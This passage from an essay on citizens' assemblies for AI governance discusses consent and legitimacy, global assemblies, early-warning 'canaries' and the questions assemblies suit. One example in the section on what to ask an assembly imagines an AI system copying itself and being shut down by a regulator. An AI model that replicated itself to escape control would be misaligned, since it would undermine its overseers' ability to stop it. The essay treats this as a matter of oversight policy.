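Governments can also break their promises to an assembly. President Emmanuel Macron told 150 French citizens in 2019 that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter". He immediately rejected three of their 149 proposals, and his government and parliament later weakened many others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

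### Can a few people consent for everyone?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has made the most important objection to giving such panels power. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that doing so requires everyone else to defer blindly to the panel's members. As Petit and Oleart quote her, "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many."

Suppose that 40% of the public supports a pause in AI development, and so do 40% of a panel's members when they first meet. After two months of hearing evidence, 65% of the panel supports it. As the members learn more, they become less like the people they are supposed to represent, so the organisers can say that most people might support a pause if they had heard the same evidence, but not that most people already support one.

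A citizen who still opposes the pause has no particular reason to accept the panel's decision. She didn't choose its members and cannot vote them out. Having people like her on the panel doesn't give her a reason either, because they may have been among the 35% who voted against the pause. Lafont would keep these panels and let them challenge officials and draw the public's attention to neglected problems, as long as other citizens remained free to make up their own minds.

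James Fishkin, who invented the method behind Meta's forums and directs the Stanford lab, thinks the panel's informed opinion is valuable because it differs from ordinary opinion. Polls often record what people say about subjects they have hardly considered. A representative group that has studied the subject shows what the public would probably conclude under better conditions, and he thinks officials should give that conclusion great weight. Mongolia's parliament went further in 2017, requiring one of these exercises before it could amend the constitution.

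Fishkin's argument gives legislators a good reason to listen, but it doesn't resolve Lafont's complaint about consent. A patient might well agree to an operation if she understood it, but the surgeon still has to ask her. Fishkin's method works best when legislators use it to inform a decision they will have to defend to voters.

Landemore replies that elected legislatures also let a few people decide for everyone else. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that a lottery gives all citizens an equal chance to serve, whereas elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. Voters choose their legislators and can dismiss them, which they cannot do with an assembly's members. But a law or a referendum could authorise an assembly and limit what it may decide, much as Parliament authorises the Bank of England to set interest rates. That would answer Lafont's objection about authorisation,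 though not her worry about blind deference.

Landemore also wants to combine assemblies with referendums, which comes closer to meeting Lafont's objection. Everyone can then hear the panel's reasons and reject its conclusion, as Irish voters did in 2024.

### Who would sit on a global assembly?

A national panel, like a national legislature, represents only one country. If a Belgian panel voted to accept some risk of extinction in return for faster economic growth, it would be accepting that risk for everyone in Kenya too.

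A global assembly would avoid this, but each of its 100 members would represent about 80 million people. A purely random draw would include about four Americans and have an 87% chance of including no Belgians. A similar assembly met in 2021, when organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change before the UN summit in Glasgow. The assembly presented a declaration there, but no government had to respond to it.

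Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five ways to consult the world about AI, including an independent global assembly and citizens' reviews of AI summits and scientific reports. A review could be attached to an existing institution. For instance, a citizens' panel could question the scientists on the UN's AI panel each year, and governments could agree in advance to respond to the citizens' recommendations.

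Landemore proposes a faster plan in three stages. First, AI chatbots would survey hundreds of millions of users on what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would draft a global constitution from the answers within months. People would then debate and revise the draft in online groups. Finally, countries would hold their own assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a global assembly would approve, change or replace the text.

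The first stage is technically feasible, since Anthropic has used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users across 159 countries in a week. But it would let AI companies use their own products to ask their customers how the world should govern AI companies. People who refuse to use chatbots would have no say, although their views are among the most relevant.

Landemore admits that a constitution drawn from such a consultation would have limited legitimacy, and that AI models can distort or flatten what people tell them. She responds that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them rather than discarding them. That history is a reason to allow a flawed start, but women fought for the vote for generations, and people left out of an AI consultation may not have that long. Landemore thinks the new constitution would work like the Universal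 Declaration of Human Rights, which campaigners and governments cite even though no court can enforce it. If so, it could shape the agenda long before it gave anyone a mandate.

### Warning signs that start a public debate

Assemblies are slow. Ireland took about 25 months to get from the first meeting on abortion to the new law. *Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, proposes using early warning signs to start the process sooner.

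Cremer and Whittlestone would first ask experts which advances might lead to AI that transforms society. The experts would map these advances, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever the first would make the second easier. An advance with many arrows leading out of it is a "canary", because once researchers achieve it, several others may soon follow. Governments would watch for the canaries, and the warning would give the public time to discuss a specific development before its effects were hard to reverse. Cremer and Whittlestone also want the public to help assess the technology, because they think people affected by AI should have a say in how it is governed.

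Anthropic said it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress in November 2026. The threshold resembled an early warning sign, but the company decided what would happen next. If a law had linked that threshold to a citizens' panel, members could have begun hearing evidence that month on whether to slow development.

The proposal leaves experts with much power over the agenda, because they choose the warning signs. If they all come from the same expert network, they may watch for rogue AI and miss mass unemployment. Including researchers with different concerns would help. The warnings also depend on companies reporting their progress honestly. AI might advance so quickly that the next sign appears before a new panel has met. A standing panel, whose members already know the subject and serve for a year or two, could begin within days.

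### What to ask an assembly

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the effective altruism movement's web forum, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it should bear. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. They cannot run an emergency response, but they can help set its limits in advance and judge afterwards whether officials kept to them.

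An assembly could, for example, recommend how long a regulator may keep an AI system shut down without a court's approval. Engineers would determine whether a particular system was copying itself, and the regulator would decide whether to shut it down immediately. A year later, the assembly could question the regulator and publish its opinion of what happened.

The division is less clear in practice, because whether people will accept a risk depends on how large they think it is. If every expert who addresses the panel gives the same probability of catastrophe, the experts may in effect have made the decision. An assembly on AI therefore needs to hear from experts who disagree, and it helps if members can call witnesses the organisers did not choose.

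The AI companies' consultations have mostly avoided asking people to weigh conflicting aims, which is what assemblies do best. Anthropic's participants did not say which principle should take priority when two conflicted, and OpenAI admits that its participants judged answers without weighing one aim against another. People easily agree that AI should be safe and helpful. It is much harder to decide whether to delay a possible cancer treatment by two years to make a catastrophe less likely, but the answer would be far more useful to a legislature.

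The original FRONTIER Act leaves open how to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks and whose lives to count, so Congress may soon need to answer both questions. Before passing such a law, Congress could put them to a citizens' assembly, promise to reply publicly to each recommendation, and then vote on the answers itself.
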